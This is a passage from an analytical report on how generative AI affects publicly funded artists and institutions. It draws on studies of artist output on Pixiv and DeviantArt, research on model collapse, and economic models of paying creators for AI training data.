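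Central government's latest offer is less generous than it looks. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the arts minister, Murray (2026), called a £1.5 billion package "substantial new funding" and pointed to a 5% increase from April 2026 for organisations with multi-year Arts Council grants. Asked whether Wales would get a matching share, the Welsh Government (2026) replied that the Treasury had confirmed the money was already part of the culture department's settlement. Campaign for the Arts' *What did the 2025 Autumn Budget mean for the arts?* calculates that the department's spending will fall by an average of 1.4% a year in real terms up to 2028–29.

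The 5% increase may not make up for inflation. The organisations' current grants date from 2023. If prices rose by 3% a year for the three years after that, a grant that stayed flat and then rose by 5% would be worth about 4% less than at the start. Part of the increase is capital money, for things like buildings and equipment. A UK government press release gives this part as £80 million over four years. Spread evenly, that is £20 million a year, while 5% of the Arts Council's main £458.5 million programme is about £23 million. A theatre should therefore ask how much of its increase it can spend on actors.

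AI could still have had a small effect that no minister mentions. A researcher could look for one with difference-in-differences, comparing council spending on culture with spending on parks or sports centres, which councils can also cut when money is short. If spending on culture began to fall relative to spending on these services only after 2022, and fell most in areas such as design or publishing, AI would be worth investigating as a cause.

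### How AI can reach publicly funded work

AI could affect publicly funded artists and institutions in at least five ways. In each case, some of the steps linking AI to the effect are documented and the rest are guesses.

| Route | Evidence so far | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Artists lose the commercial work that supports them between grants | Freelance writers have lost routine work | Grant-funded artists make less art as a result |
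| Subsidised institutions earn less | Human-made stock images lost sales on one platform | Museums and orchestras have lost income |
| Applicants write more bids with AI | One arts company writes bids much faster | AI has increased the number of bids |
| Institutions use AI themselves | The same company saved time | Institutions hire or commission fewer people |
| AI programmes compete for public money | Culture is losing ground in British spending plans | AI programmes are getting the money |

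Lost commercial work is the most likely of these to matter already. Suppose a playwright lives on 10,000 a year in grants and 15,000 from writing product descriptions. If AI replaces half of the product description work, the playwright loses 30% of their income, but the loss doesn't appear in the arts council's accounts. The playwright may or may not then write fewer plays, depending on how they use the freed time. Funders could learn how common this is by asking applicants for their income by source over the past three years.

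Institutions face a similar risk. An orchestra might get 40% of its budget from the government and 5% from recording music for films and games. Losing half the recording work would cost it 2.5% of its budget, about the same as a 6% cut in its grant. Museums that license pictures could lose customers who would accept any photograph of a harbour, though not those who need a particular painting. Ticket sales are probably the safest source of income.

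AI-written bids can save applicants time overall while giving assessors more work. For example, a fund might award 300 grants from 1,000 bids, each of which takes the applicant four days to write and the assessors two hours to read. AI could then cut the writing time to half a day per bid, and the number of bids could double.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a grant | 30% | 15% |
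| Applicants' total time | 4,000 days | 1,000 days |
| Assessors' total time | 2,000 hours | 4,000 hours |

Each applicant is half as likely to get a grant, but applicants as a group waste far less time. The funder pays for the extra reading, possibly from the grant budget.

Applicants were paying for help before they had AI. Hodge found that large organisations employed people just to handle Arts Council applications and that smaller ones often hired consultants, so public money for art was being spent on applications. AI could free some of that money for art, but it also makes a well-written form a worse guide to who deserves the grant. The forms were never an ideal guide, and one applicant told Hodge of nearly reaching the end before finding a question about what would be on stage.

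Bids can rise for reasons other than AI, because artists also apply for more grants when they lose council funding or commercial work. To estimate AI's effect, a funder could compare bids to a scheme that relies on long written forms with bids to one that relies on auditions or portfolios. If bids rose by 60% in the first and 20% in the second, AI would be a plausible explanation for much of the 40-percentage-point gap.

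When publicly funded institutions use AI, public spending can stay the same while the money goes to different people. A theatre that generates its posters and spends the savings on another actor has moved public money from an illustrator to a performer. Its annual report would probably show lower marketing costs and a larger cast, which most funders would welcome.

The claim that AI programmes have taken money from culture is the weakest of the five. British plans increase departments' spending by an average of 1.5% a year in real terms while cutting culture's, but culture's budget is so small that many other things could have caused the cut. Campaign for the Arts' *What did the 2025 Spending Review mean for the arts?* puts the culture department's share of planned day-to-day and investment spending at 0.36%, compared with 34% for health. Showing that AI was responsible would require evidence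 of a decision to move money from culture to AI.

### What funders can require of applicants

National laws give funders little guidance. UNESCO counted 148 AI laws worldwide, and only one had culture as its main subject. Jordi Baltà Portolés, the UNESCO report's principal editor, told Tsimitakis that policy responses had generally been slow (*We Need A Stronger Recognition Of Culture In International Frameworks*, 2026). The exceptions he named included the principles on generative AI and creative work issued by Creative Australia, the national arts funder.

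A funder that writes its own rules has to decide separately about AI in the application and AI in the work. Banning AI from applications is hard to justify if the funder accepts bids written by consultants, and the ban would most disadvantage people who can't afford a consultant. It would also be hard to enforce. If 2,000 applicants all wrote their own bids and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, the funder would accuse 20 honest people. Holding applicants responsible for the accuracy of the bid, however they wrote it, avoids this problem. Assessors would also learn more from hearing shortlisted applicants talk about their plans than from reading another page of text.

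A fund should require human makers for the funded work only if the purpose of the grant depends on them. A grant to keep a craft alive needs human makers, for example, while a grant to brighten up a housing estate doesn't. Setting a rule is harder for film funds, because almost any production may use AI somewhere, for instance to clean up sound, and a blanket ban would rule out uses that nobody objects to.

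The simplest useful rule is for funders to ask applicants to show AI spending in their budgets. A film-maker applying for 100,000, for example, would state how much will go to people, how much will go to AI tools, and which tasks the AI will do. The funder can then compare the plan with the final accounts, and after a few years it will know whether its grants are paying for less human work. A yes-or-no question about AI use would be less informative, because nearly everyone would soon answer yes.

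### When public archives become training data

Public money has also paid for a large stock of work, including radio and television programmes, digitised newspapers and concert recordings. AI companies can use this work as training data. The public doesn't lose the work when companies train on it, so the dispute is about who gains from the new use and whether the people who made the work get a share.

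Suppose an archive has spent 2 million digitising its collection. Three AI companies would each pay 500,000 for access, or one of them would pay 900,000 for exclusive access.

| Choice | Archive receives | Who else is likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Free release | 0 | All developers, and users if competition lowers prices |
| The same licence for all three | 1,500,000 | The three companies and their users |
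| Exclusive licence | 900,000 | Mainly the company that bought it |

The exclusive deal brings in less money here and gives one company an advantage that taxpayers paid for, though it looks attractive to an archive with only one offer. Free release can still be the best choice, for example when a language has few speakers. The national archive may hold much of the best recorded speech in that language, and the public might gain more from AI that works well in it than from a modest fee.

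An archive can't always make that choice, because owning a tape doesn't mean owning the rights to what is on it. A broadcaster may have bought the right to air a drama while the writer, composer and actors kept other rights. Contracts from the 1980s won't mention AI training, so the archive has to check them, perhaps with help from collecting societies, before it can license anything. The archive is also in a weak bargaining position over material that has been freely available online, since companies may already have copied it. Unreleased recordings and accurate catalogue descriptions are worth more in a negotiation.

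Even a good licence may bring nothing to the people who make new work. If the archive earns 1.5 million and the ministry then cuts the archive's grant by 1.5 million, the AI companies have in effect paid the treasury. Before signing a licence, an archive that wants the money to reach creators needs the ministry to agree that the fee will not reduce its grant.

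## Testing whether lower income means less human work

Artists who earn less don't necessarily produce less work. Some accept lower pay for the same work, and others support their art with another job. In books, for example, revenue per self-published genre novel fell in 2025, while the number of new ebooks without detectable AI text held up. Researchers therefore need to measure whether people are making fewer stories, pictures and songs separately from what they are paid.

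### Why artists take other jobs

Conventional economics assumes that people work to earn income and would rather have free time. In *A Work-Preference Model of Artist Behaviour*, a 1994 book chapter, the Australian economist David Throsby proposed a different model, in which artists want to spend all their working time on art and take other work only to cover their living costs. Similarly, Abbing writes in *Support for artists* that artists who receive more money use it to work more hours on their art, not to take time off.

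If an artist's total working time is fixed, the model gives

hours on art = (outside pay × total hours − income needed) ÷ (outside pay − art pay)

where both pay rates are per hour. Suppose an illustrator works 2,000 hours a year and needs 30,000 to live on. Drawing graphic novels earns 5 an hour and commercial commissions earn 25. The illustrator then loses the commissions to AI and takes a job in a shop.

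| Outside work | Pay per hour | Hours on graphic novels | Hours on outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shop job | 20 | 667 | 1,333 |
| Worse-paid shop job | 15 | 0 | 2,000 |

The graphic novels earn as much per hour as before, but the illustrator spends a third less time on them, or gives them up altogether. The loss is even larger if commissions also count as creative work, since the illustrator's total drawing time falls from 2,000 hours to 667 with the better shop job.

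Rengers and Madden, in *Living Art* (2000), tested the model on a 1993 survey of Australian artists. Among writers, painters and other creators who also had work outside the arts, a doubling of outside pay was associated with 2.6 more hours of art a week, compared with 3.1 more hours for performers. This supports the model's least obvious prediction, that better pay outside the arts leads artists to spend more time on art.

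But the effect is much weaker than in the example. The survey's estimate implies that a drop in outside pay from 25 to 20 would reduce the illustrator's time on art by about 43 hours a year, compared with 333 under the formula. Another result contradicts the model, as artists paid twice as much for their art spent about six fewer hours a week on it. Rengers and Madden suggest that the survey mixed struggling artists with established ones who treat art as a regular job and work normal hours. The survey also compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show how one artist responds to a pay cut.

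The model also assumes that the illustrator can find another job straight away. An illustrator who loses commissions and finds no other job has more free time, and may draw more until their savings run out. The count of new work could therefore rise in the first year before it falls.

Even so, outside income pays for a lot of art. Australian artists earned an average of 54,500 Australian dollars in 2021–22, according to *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills* (Nicholson, 2024). Only 23,200 of that came from their creative work, while 15,300 came from arts-related work and 16,000 from jobs outside the arts.

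### Napster and Italian opera

Napster, a file-sharing program launched in 1999, let millions of people get music without paying for it. Revenue from recorded music fell sharply, and many people expected good new music to become scarce, as NBER's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012) recounts.

Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, used three measures to test whether the quality of new music had fallen. The first was how well each year's releases were represented on critics' retrospective lists of the best music. The other two used sales and radio play. Listeners lose interest in most songs as they age, but they should keep listening to better ones for longer. If songs from 2000 got more airplay at ten years old than songs from 1990 had at the same age, that would suggest that 2000 was the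 better year. Waldfogel found no fall in quality on any measure, and the sales and airplay measures suggested a rise.

These measures track the music people valued most. They don't show how many musicians gave up, and the music might have been even better if revenue had held up. Waldfogel also points out that the cost of bringing music to market fell in the same period, so musicians could afford to release songs that earned less.

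In *Copyrights and Creativity*, Giorcelli and Moser (2020) studied the opposite change, a rise in income, and found that output responded. Napoleon's victories brought copyright to some Italian states before others. The timing depended on battles, so it is unlikely that states adopted copyright because their opera houses were already thriving. Giorcelli and Moser compared opera production in states with and without copyright. Copyright significantly increased the number of new operas and raised their quality, judged by both immediate success and how long they lasted. The main reason for caution is that French rule may have changed other things that helped opera.

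The two results are compatible because costs fell in only one case. Musicians after Napster lost income, but their costs also fell. Copyright raised Italian composers' potential income without making operas easier to write. A songwriter who uses AI to produce demos is in roughly the same position as the musicians after Napster. An illustrator who draws everything by hand faces lower income while each piece, like the composers' operas, takes as much work as before.

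Many artists are in that second group by choice. Most of the 378 professionals surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) strongly opposed using AI, and many had found ways to refuse it. Musicians also faced roughly the same competitors after Napster as before, while AI adds new ones. The music industry's experience is therefore probably too reassuring a guide for artists who don't use AI.

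### Illustrators on Pixiv

The most detailed evidence on output comes from Pixiv, the Japanese site for anime and manga art. In October 2022 the American company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style. By November, AI-generated work made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of comics, because the tool couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

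Kim and colleagues used this difference to compare 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. Until then, the two groups' uploads had followed similar trends. Over the next six months, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer works than they would have if they had kept pace with comic artists. Fewer than 0.5% of them switched to posting mainly AI pictures, so the result is largely about people who carried on without AI.

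The fall was uneven. The most prolific 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least prolific half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced artists may have used AI for sketches or details, which the site's AI label wouldn't show.

The larger fall among illustrators who used Pixiv to sell work, 14.3%, is doubtful evidence that lost income discouraged them. The study's regression results show that this figure measures how far they fell behind commercial comic artists, who posted about 12% more after the launch relative to other comic artists. Compared with other illustrators, commercial illustrators posted about 6% more. The commercial comic artists may have been responding to something unrelated to AI, such as the return of large fan conventions after the pandemic.

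Attention fell much further than uploads. Viewers on Pixiv bookmark pictures they want to keep, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics. In their first three months, AI pictures drew about 63 bookmarks a month each, compared with 75 for other illustrations. But newcomers who used AI posted 15 illustrations a month, ten times as many as established illustrators. This dilution of attention matters for income because artists on Pixiv attract viewers with free pictures and then sell them subscriptions or books.

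To see whether competition from AI pictures explained these falls, Kim and colleagues compared franchises such as Pokémon and the video game Genshin Impact. For each one they calculated

AI share = monthly AI illustrations after the launch ÷ monthly illustrations before it

A franchise with 1,000 illustrations a month before the launch and 500 AI illustrations a month afterwards would score 0.5. Their estimates imply that the effect on bookmarks was about 45% worse in such a franchise than in one with no AI pictures. For uploads, the difference was only about 7% and not statistically significant at the 5% level. Competition took attention away from human artists, but most of them kept drawing for the smaller audience, much as a model in which people want to make art would predict.

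Some illustrators changed what they drew. Among the 15% whose usual tags were most popular with AI users, the share of work carrying such tags fell by roughly two percentage points, from about a fifth. Illustrators in the franchises with the most AI pictures also drew from slightly more franchises, about one extra a month for every 17 illustrators. These changes are small and could be good or bad for variety. An artist who tries a new subject adds to the range of work on the site, but one who drops a favourite subject because it is full of AI pictures may care less about the new work.

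The data end in March 2023. Repeating the study today would need a different comparison group, because current tools can keep a character consistent from one image to the next, so they can compete with comics too.

### Posting less or making less

Kim and colleagues counted uploads to only one site, Pixiv. An illustrator who posts less there may be drawing less, or may be posting elsewhere or keeping new pictures for paying subscribers. The difference matters to a funder because a grant can pay for an artist's time to draw but won't do much about distrust of a website.

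In November 2022, the American art site DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and, by default, made all its users' art available for training it, which gave them a strong reason to distrust the site. DeviantArt reversed the default after two days, but many artists had already stopped posting or closed their accounts. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists who didn't use AI with 559 craft artists, who make things like jewellery and dolls. By the end of 2023, the digital artists were posting 21% less than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, though a different statistical method put the fall at 12%.

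Lin then looked at 1,467 of these artists who also posted on Instagram. Their DeviantArt posts fell by 24%, but their Instagram posts fell by only 6%, which was indistinguishable from no change. Lin concludes that the artists were making as much art as before but withholding some of it from DeviantArt. They weren't holding back their best work, since the pictures they kept off DeviantArt did no better on Instagram, relative to the ones they posted on both sites, than before DreamUp.

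That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The margin of error on the Instagram figure runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%, so a moderate fall in production could have gone undetected. Lin's paper also found evidence that AI art drew attention away from human artists on Pixiv but not on DeviantArt, which is another reason to think that protest, or fear of imitation, caused most of the fall on DeviantArt.

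A study of photographers by Peukert and colleagues, summarised in Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, isolates the reaction to AI training more cleanly. It tested whether people share less when AI developers can use what they share. A stock-image site had released 25,000 photographs for AI research. According to Lin, photographers whose pictures were in the release cut their new uploads by 40% and were more likely to leave the site. Professionals and popular photographers reacted most strongly. Competition from AI images can't easily explain this, because it would also have affected photographers on the same site whose pictures weren't released. But here too, a photographer who stopped uploading may have kept taking pictures.

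Such distrust can persist after its cause is removed. Lin describes research by Huang, Fu and Ghose, who found that artists on the Chinese art site LOFTER published 40 to 50% fewer works after the site introduced an image generator. Their output stayed low even after the site removed it.

Kim and colleagues argue that the other studies found larger effects partly because they followed successful artists, such as those featured on DeviantArt's daily page. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the most prolific 1% on Pixiv cut their uploads by only about 15%. Protest probably contributed more to the larger falls, because DeviantArt and the stock-image site had used their own users' work for AI training, while NovelAI came from a company outside Pixiv.

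Artists who withhold work in protest might share it again if a site asked for permission first, even if they earned no more, but this wouldn't bring back viewers who now look at AI pictures. A collecting society could find out which problem its members have by asking the same people each year how many works they finished, how many they published and where. If members finish as many works as before but publish fewer, the society should examine consent before it asks for production grants.

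### Beginners who never start

All these studies followed people who were already posting. Kim and colleagues included only artists with work on Pixiv before the launch, and Lin included only artists DeviantArt had featured before 2021, so neither study could count people who decided not to learn to draw.

Such losses would take years to show up in the amount of work produced. In a profession of 10,000 illustrators, for example, 400 might retire each year and be replaced by 400 newly trained people. If training takes five years and AI halves the number of people who start it, the number of new illustrators would not fall until five years later.

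| Years after the fall in beginners | New illustrators a year | Working illustrators |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 from now on | 10,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 9,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 7,000 |
| 30 | 200 | 5,000 |

The profession looks healthy for five years. By the time a ministry notices that there are fewer illustrators, training more takes at least another five years, and some of the people who would have taught them have retired.

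AI can also replace the work that beginners learn from. Animators used to learn by drawing the frames between key poses, and designers by making cheap logos. Suppose a junior animator costs a studio 30,000 a year and takes up 5,000 worth of a senior colleague's time, but draws frames that the studio would otherwise buy for 28,000. Training the junior costs the studio a net 7,000, which it may accept in order to have a skilled animator later. If AI can draw the frames for 3,000, the net cost rises to 32,000. The studio might still benefit in the long run, but a rival could hire the animator once they are trained. Each studio therefore has a reason to leave training to the others, even if all of them will need skilled animators in ten years.

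Youth employment in American media industries tended to fall where employers wanted more AI skills, which fits this pattern but is only a correlation. A lost first job also matters less in fields where people can learn by practising at home and posting the results.

Pixiv gives a little evidence about those people. In the six months after NovelAI's launch, 109,495 illustrators who didn't mainly use AI posted on the site for the first time, compared with 23,145 who did. Among newcomers who didn't mainly use AI, there were about 13 illustrators for every comic artist, compared with 11 among established users. One might expect a lower ratio among newcomers if AI had put beginners off illustration in particular. The higher ratio is reassuring about the first few months, but it isn't strong evidence, because beginners may always start with single pictures and move on to comics later. Many of the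 newcomers would also have learned to draw before the tool existed.

Art school applications are a better early sign than enrolment of whether young people still want to learn creative work, because enrolment can hide a large fall in interest. If a school has 100 places and 500 applicants, applications can drop by half without leaving a place empty. Applications are best compared between courses that AI affects differently, such as illustration and ceramics.

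Collecting societies and unions can track the next stage, since many of them record when someone first registers a work or receives a first payment. They should count how many of each year's newcomers are still earning from their work three years later. If that number falls but applications do not, people still want to learn the craft but there is too little paid work for beginners. Funded apprenticeships could address that shortage more directly than grants to established artists.

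## Testing whether future AI models need new human work

People who want AI companies to pay creators often argue that the companies may suffer too if fewer people learn to write or draw, because their models learn from human work. This argument assumes that a developer who already has most of the world's books and pictures would still be worse off without a steady supply of new ones. The best-known reason to think so is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models.

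### How copies of copies lose variety

A normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult heights, can stand in for the AI model. In each round, a researcher draws *n* new values from the current curve and calculates their average and variance (the average squared distance from the average). The curve for the next round has that average and variance.

The variance tends to come out slightly too small each time, because the average of a sample lies closer to the sampled values than the true average does. The expected shrinkage is a factor of 1 − 1/*n* per round, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, show for the first fit. After *k* rounds

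expected variance = starting variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*

| Samples per round | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Rounds until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | about 693,000 |

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when calculating the variance removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still goes to zero, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *n*. Both can be true because the variance shrinks towards zero in most runs but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant. For example, suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one round of each leaves only 75% of the original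 variance.

Suresh and colleagues also calculated how long a word survives if each model learns only from the previous model's text. A word that appeared λ times in the original survives *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*). After ten rounds, that minimum is about 10% for a word that appeared once, 63% for one that appeared ten times and almost 100% for one that appeared a hundred times. Rare material, such as dialect words and minor genres, would therefore disappear long before ordinary prose.

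### Keeping the original data

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the idea famous. The researchers trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model chooses between when it predicts real text. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text, but the damage was minor when they mixed 10% of it into each round.

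In practice, developers keep their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the effects of replacing the original data with synthetic data (the output of earlier models) and of adding synthetic data to it. They trained small language models on short children's stories. Errors rose each round when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but stayed level or fell when the synthetic stories were added to them. Making the replacement dataset larger each round slowed the rise in errors but didn't stop it.

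They explain the difference with a simpler model in which each round adds some error. The table shows the approximate total error, counting the first model's error as 1.

| Training data | Error added in round *i* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Replaced by an ever larger synthetic set | 1/*i* | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulated | 1/*i*² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

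The last total never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in this experiment. The result therefore shows that keeping a fixed body of text stops models drifting away from it, but not whether people need to have written that text. Accumulation also worked less well for pictures. Image models trained on faces still produced men and women, but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

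Researchers have disagreed partly because they use "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had got worse, while Gerstgrasser's team read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely under realistic conditions but that models will lose some rare material, though they can't say how much.

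The results from 2026 are also mixed, mostly because the studies use different set-ups. Turgeman and Tirer studied the case of a developer who keeps all earlier data and can't tell human from synthetic data. Even if every later batch is synthetic, the expected loss of variance never exceeds twice the loss from the first fit. With 100 original samples, at least 98% of the variance remains, compared with 37% after 100 rounds in which each new batch replaces the earlier data. If each batch contains a fixed share of new human data, however small, the model eventually recovers the true distribution.

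However, recovery can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error in the estimated average takes about twice as much data, the same as with human data alone. If 90% is synthetic, the paper's equations imply that it takes about 32 times as much. More than half of Amazon's new ebooks in 2025 contained AI text, so a developer who collected new books indiscriminately could already be near the point where recovery slows. Detecting and filtering out AI text would then be very valuable.

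Results are less hopeful when models discard the data from earlier rounds. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a type of model often used for images learned each round from 10% fresh real data and 90% of its own latest output, and it still drifted away from the original. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. However, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that synthetic data, used judiciously, can improve a model in some settings.

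Commercial models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web, so the risk of model collapse is a weak argument for funding new novels. It is a better argument for preserving archives of older human work and recording who made what.

### Three things developers may need from people

Developers don't need new books to have enough text to train a model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to Schaeffer and colleagues, who cite an estimate that about a quadrillion tokens of text exist. About 1.45 million of the ebooks that Amazon added in 2025 had no detectable AI text. If each contained 100,000 tokens, they would total 145 billion, just under 1% of what Llama 3 used.

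Developers also need fresh material about new events, slang and styles. A model can't generate reliable reports of an election that took place after its training ended. There is some evidence of a shortage of such material. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that traffic to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT arrived. As users got their answers from AI instead, they posted fewer new ones for models to learn from.

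AI companies pay for some new material. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) lists OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer for archived and new stories, and Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit. These deals cover news and conversation, so they are poor evidence that companies would pay for new poetry. Someone still has to invent a new drawing style, but a handful of pictures may be enough to copy it, since image tools can already work from a reference picture that the user supplies.

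The third need is human judgement of which output is good. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so developers can generate huge numbers of attempts and keep the correct ones. Computers have no such check for whether a joke is funny. Poor selection can also do harm. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research in which biased selection of samples made collapse happen faster.

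| Need | Synthetic data | Paid specialists | User feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data | Can add a lot if developers keep human data | Too expensive at this scale | Plentiful, but much of it is requests and corrections |
| Fresh material | Can only rework what the model has | Can supply selected subjects | Can supply some, since users mention events and upload pictures |
| Judgement of quality | Works where a computer can check the answer | Well suited | Well suited to what pleases people now |

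A trillion new words from specialists would cost 100 billion at 0.10 a word. But a developer who only needs specialists to compare 100,000 pairs of short stories would pay 500,000 at 5 a pair.

User feedback is even cheaper. People already make billions of pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, and each time someone keeps one version and rejects another, they provide a judgement that a developer could use. Shumailov and colleagues expected data about people's interactions with models to become increasingly valuable. Yang and Zhang acknowledge that such feedback can be important in training but leave it out of their analysis. Neither paper measures how far feedback can replace new creative work.

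A ministry could fund a direct test of how much new creative work matters to AI models. Researchers would train two otherwise identical models on the same amount of data, one with human work up to 2022 and the other with human work up to 2026. Both would have access to current news. Readers would then compare stories from the two models without knowing which model wrote which. If they couldn't tell the difference, four years of new fiction would have added little that readers notice.

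### Whether AI help makes work more alike

People's choices may be a poor guide to what keeps culture varied. Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that readers rated stories more highly when the writers could take ideas from an AI model, but that these stories were more alike than those written without help. Someone who reads twenty of them may get bored, even though each is better on its own, and no individual writer has a reason to prevent that.

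Also in 2024, Padmakumar and He found a similar loss of variety in essays when people wrote with a model adjusted using human feedback, but not when they wrote with the unadjusted version. This suggests that training models to please people may make the models' output less varied.

Experiments like these give everyone a similar task and the same tool, so they may overstate how much AI reduces variety in a real market. On the stock-image platform that admitted AI pictures, overall variety rose slightly because artists using AI added different kinds of pictures. AI's effect on variety therefore depends partly on whether it helps the same people make the same kinds of work or brings in people who want to make something else.

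Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models how a market might lose variety. Creators can make a work by hand, at a cost, or get one from AI for nothing. The income of a work in a given niche is proportional to

(share of the audience ÷ share of the works)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and AI floods a popular genre until its share of works is four times its share of the audience, income per work halves compared with a genre where the two shares are equal. In a neglected genre with a quarter as many works as its audience would justify, income per work doubles. People will still not make works for that genre by hand unless the extra income covers their costs and beats what they could earn from free AI output, so the shortage persists.

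In this model, creators can't choose what the AI makes for them. But current tools follow detailed instructions, so an enthusiast for a neglected genre may be able to fill the gap cheaply. The model is more convincing for creators who accept the AI's first output.

Dai and colleagues describe a "curse of precision" through which the loss of variety could hurt AI companies. As models improve, people rely on them more and their work becomes more alike, so the next model learns less from it. The model could then deteriorate even if its developer keeps buying new work credited to humans. This is a theoretical prediction, and models have so far kept improving, but it gives companies a reason to care about how people work as well as how much they produce.

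### When free training data helps and when it backfires

Yang and Zhang analyse what happens if AI companies can train on creators' work without paying. Their model has two periods. In the first, creators decide whether to work by hand, use AI or make nothing. The AI company then trains a better AI model on older human work and the good human work from the first period. In the second period, creators choose again.

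In their charts, with values scaled up here for readability, a good work is worth 100 to the public. Its creator gets 60 if it is human-made but 36 if it is AI-made, because copyright protects AI output less. Working by hand costs 30 and using AI costs 5. A creator with a skill of 0.7 makes a good work 70% of the time by hand, or 52% with a model whose quality is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

- By hand, the creator expects 0.7 × 60 − 30 = 12.
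- With AI, the creator expects 0.52 × 36 − 5 = 13.7.

So this creator uses AI, even though the result is worse on average. If the AI company also pays 10 for each good human work it trains on, working by hand brings in 0.7 × 70 − 30 = 19, and the creator goes back to working by hand.

When the company already has plenty of unused older work, it doesn't need this extra human work for training. Payment then only makes AI more expensive to develop. Free use produces the best model, the highest later income for creators as a group and the greatest overall benefit. Creators gain because many of them use the better model.

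The result changes when the company has used up the older work. Solving Yang and Zhang's equations with the same values gives these results:

| Payment per good human work used | Creators working by hand in the first period | Quality of the next model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 26% | 0.40 |

A moderate payment leads to more human work and a better model. At 100 per work, the company finds training too expensive and buys nothing, so creators aren't paid and the model doesn't improve.

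The benefit of payment also depends on how strongly copyright protects AI output. If protection is weak, people have more reason to create without AI even when they aren't paid, and free use can still be the better policy. Strong protection encourages them to use AI and makes payment more useful.

Applying this to a real medium requires knowing whether its training data is scarce. Yang and Zhang give video as an example of abundance and text as an example of scarcity. The video example may be out of date because video tools have advanced so much since their December 2025 draft. For text, the ebook calculation suggests that a shortage of words would not be a good reason to pay novelists, though a shortage of writing on particular subjects or in particular languages might be.

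Yang and Zhang's model probably exaggerates how strongly human work responds to money. It assumes that creators care only about income, but most illustrators on Pixiv kept posting even as AI pictures took much of their audience. If people will make the work anyway, paying them may be fair but won't do much to improve the next AI model. Yang and Zhang also assume that only human work can improve AI, though they say their conclusions hold as long as human work is more useful than AI output, which is easier to defend.

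### Why needed work may still go unpaid

Even if AI developers need new human work, they may all be unwilling to pay for it. Suppose a programme of new fiction in a small language costs 10 million and would be worth 3 million to each of five developers. It would be worth 15 million to the five together, which is more than it costs, but a developer who paid for it alone would lose 7 million. If four of them shared the cost equally, each would gain 0.5 million, while the fifth would gain 3 million without paying. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

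This free-rider problem exists because it is hard to stop rivals from using published work. They may be able to copy it from the web. If they can't, they may still learn from it indirectly by training on the output of a model that was trained on it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which developers already train small "student" models on the output of larger ones.

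A developer can avoid sharing the benefit by commissioning work and keeping it private. This is one reason to pay specialists, whose examples never need to be published. Private commissions may solve the developer's problem, but they don't give the public new books to read.

Copyright can reduce free-riding by requiring every developer to pay for the work it uses, but the price may be too low to finance more work. An AI company with 10,000 detective novels loses almost nothing by leaving one out, so no single author can charge much, even though the company might suffer if all of them stopped writing. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this point. If highly unusual works are very rare, then as a collection grows, removing any one work eventually has almost no effect on what AI can produce. If they are more common, some works remain essential.

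In Dai and colleagues' model, a dominant AI company underpays all creators, and underpays the most original ones by the largest margin, because it prefers data that represents what most people make. Being irreplaceable helps a creator only if the buyer wants what only they can provide. A novelist with a strange new style may get the worst offer even if leaving out their work would harm future models the most.

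## Designing grants, basic incomes and tax reliefs

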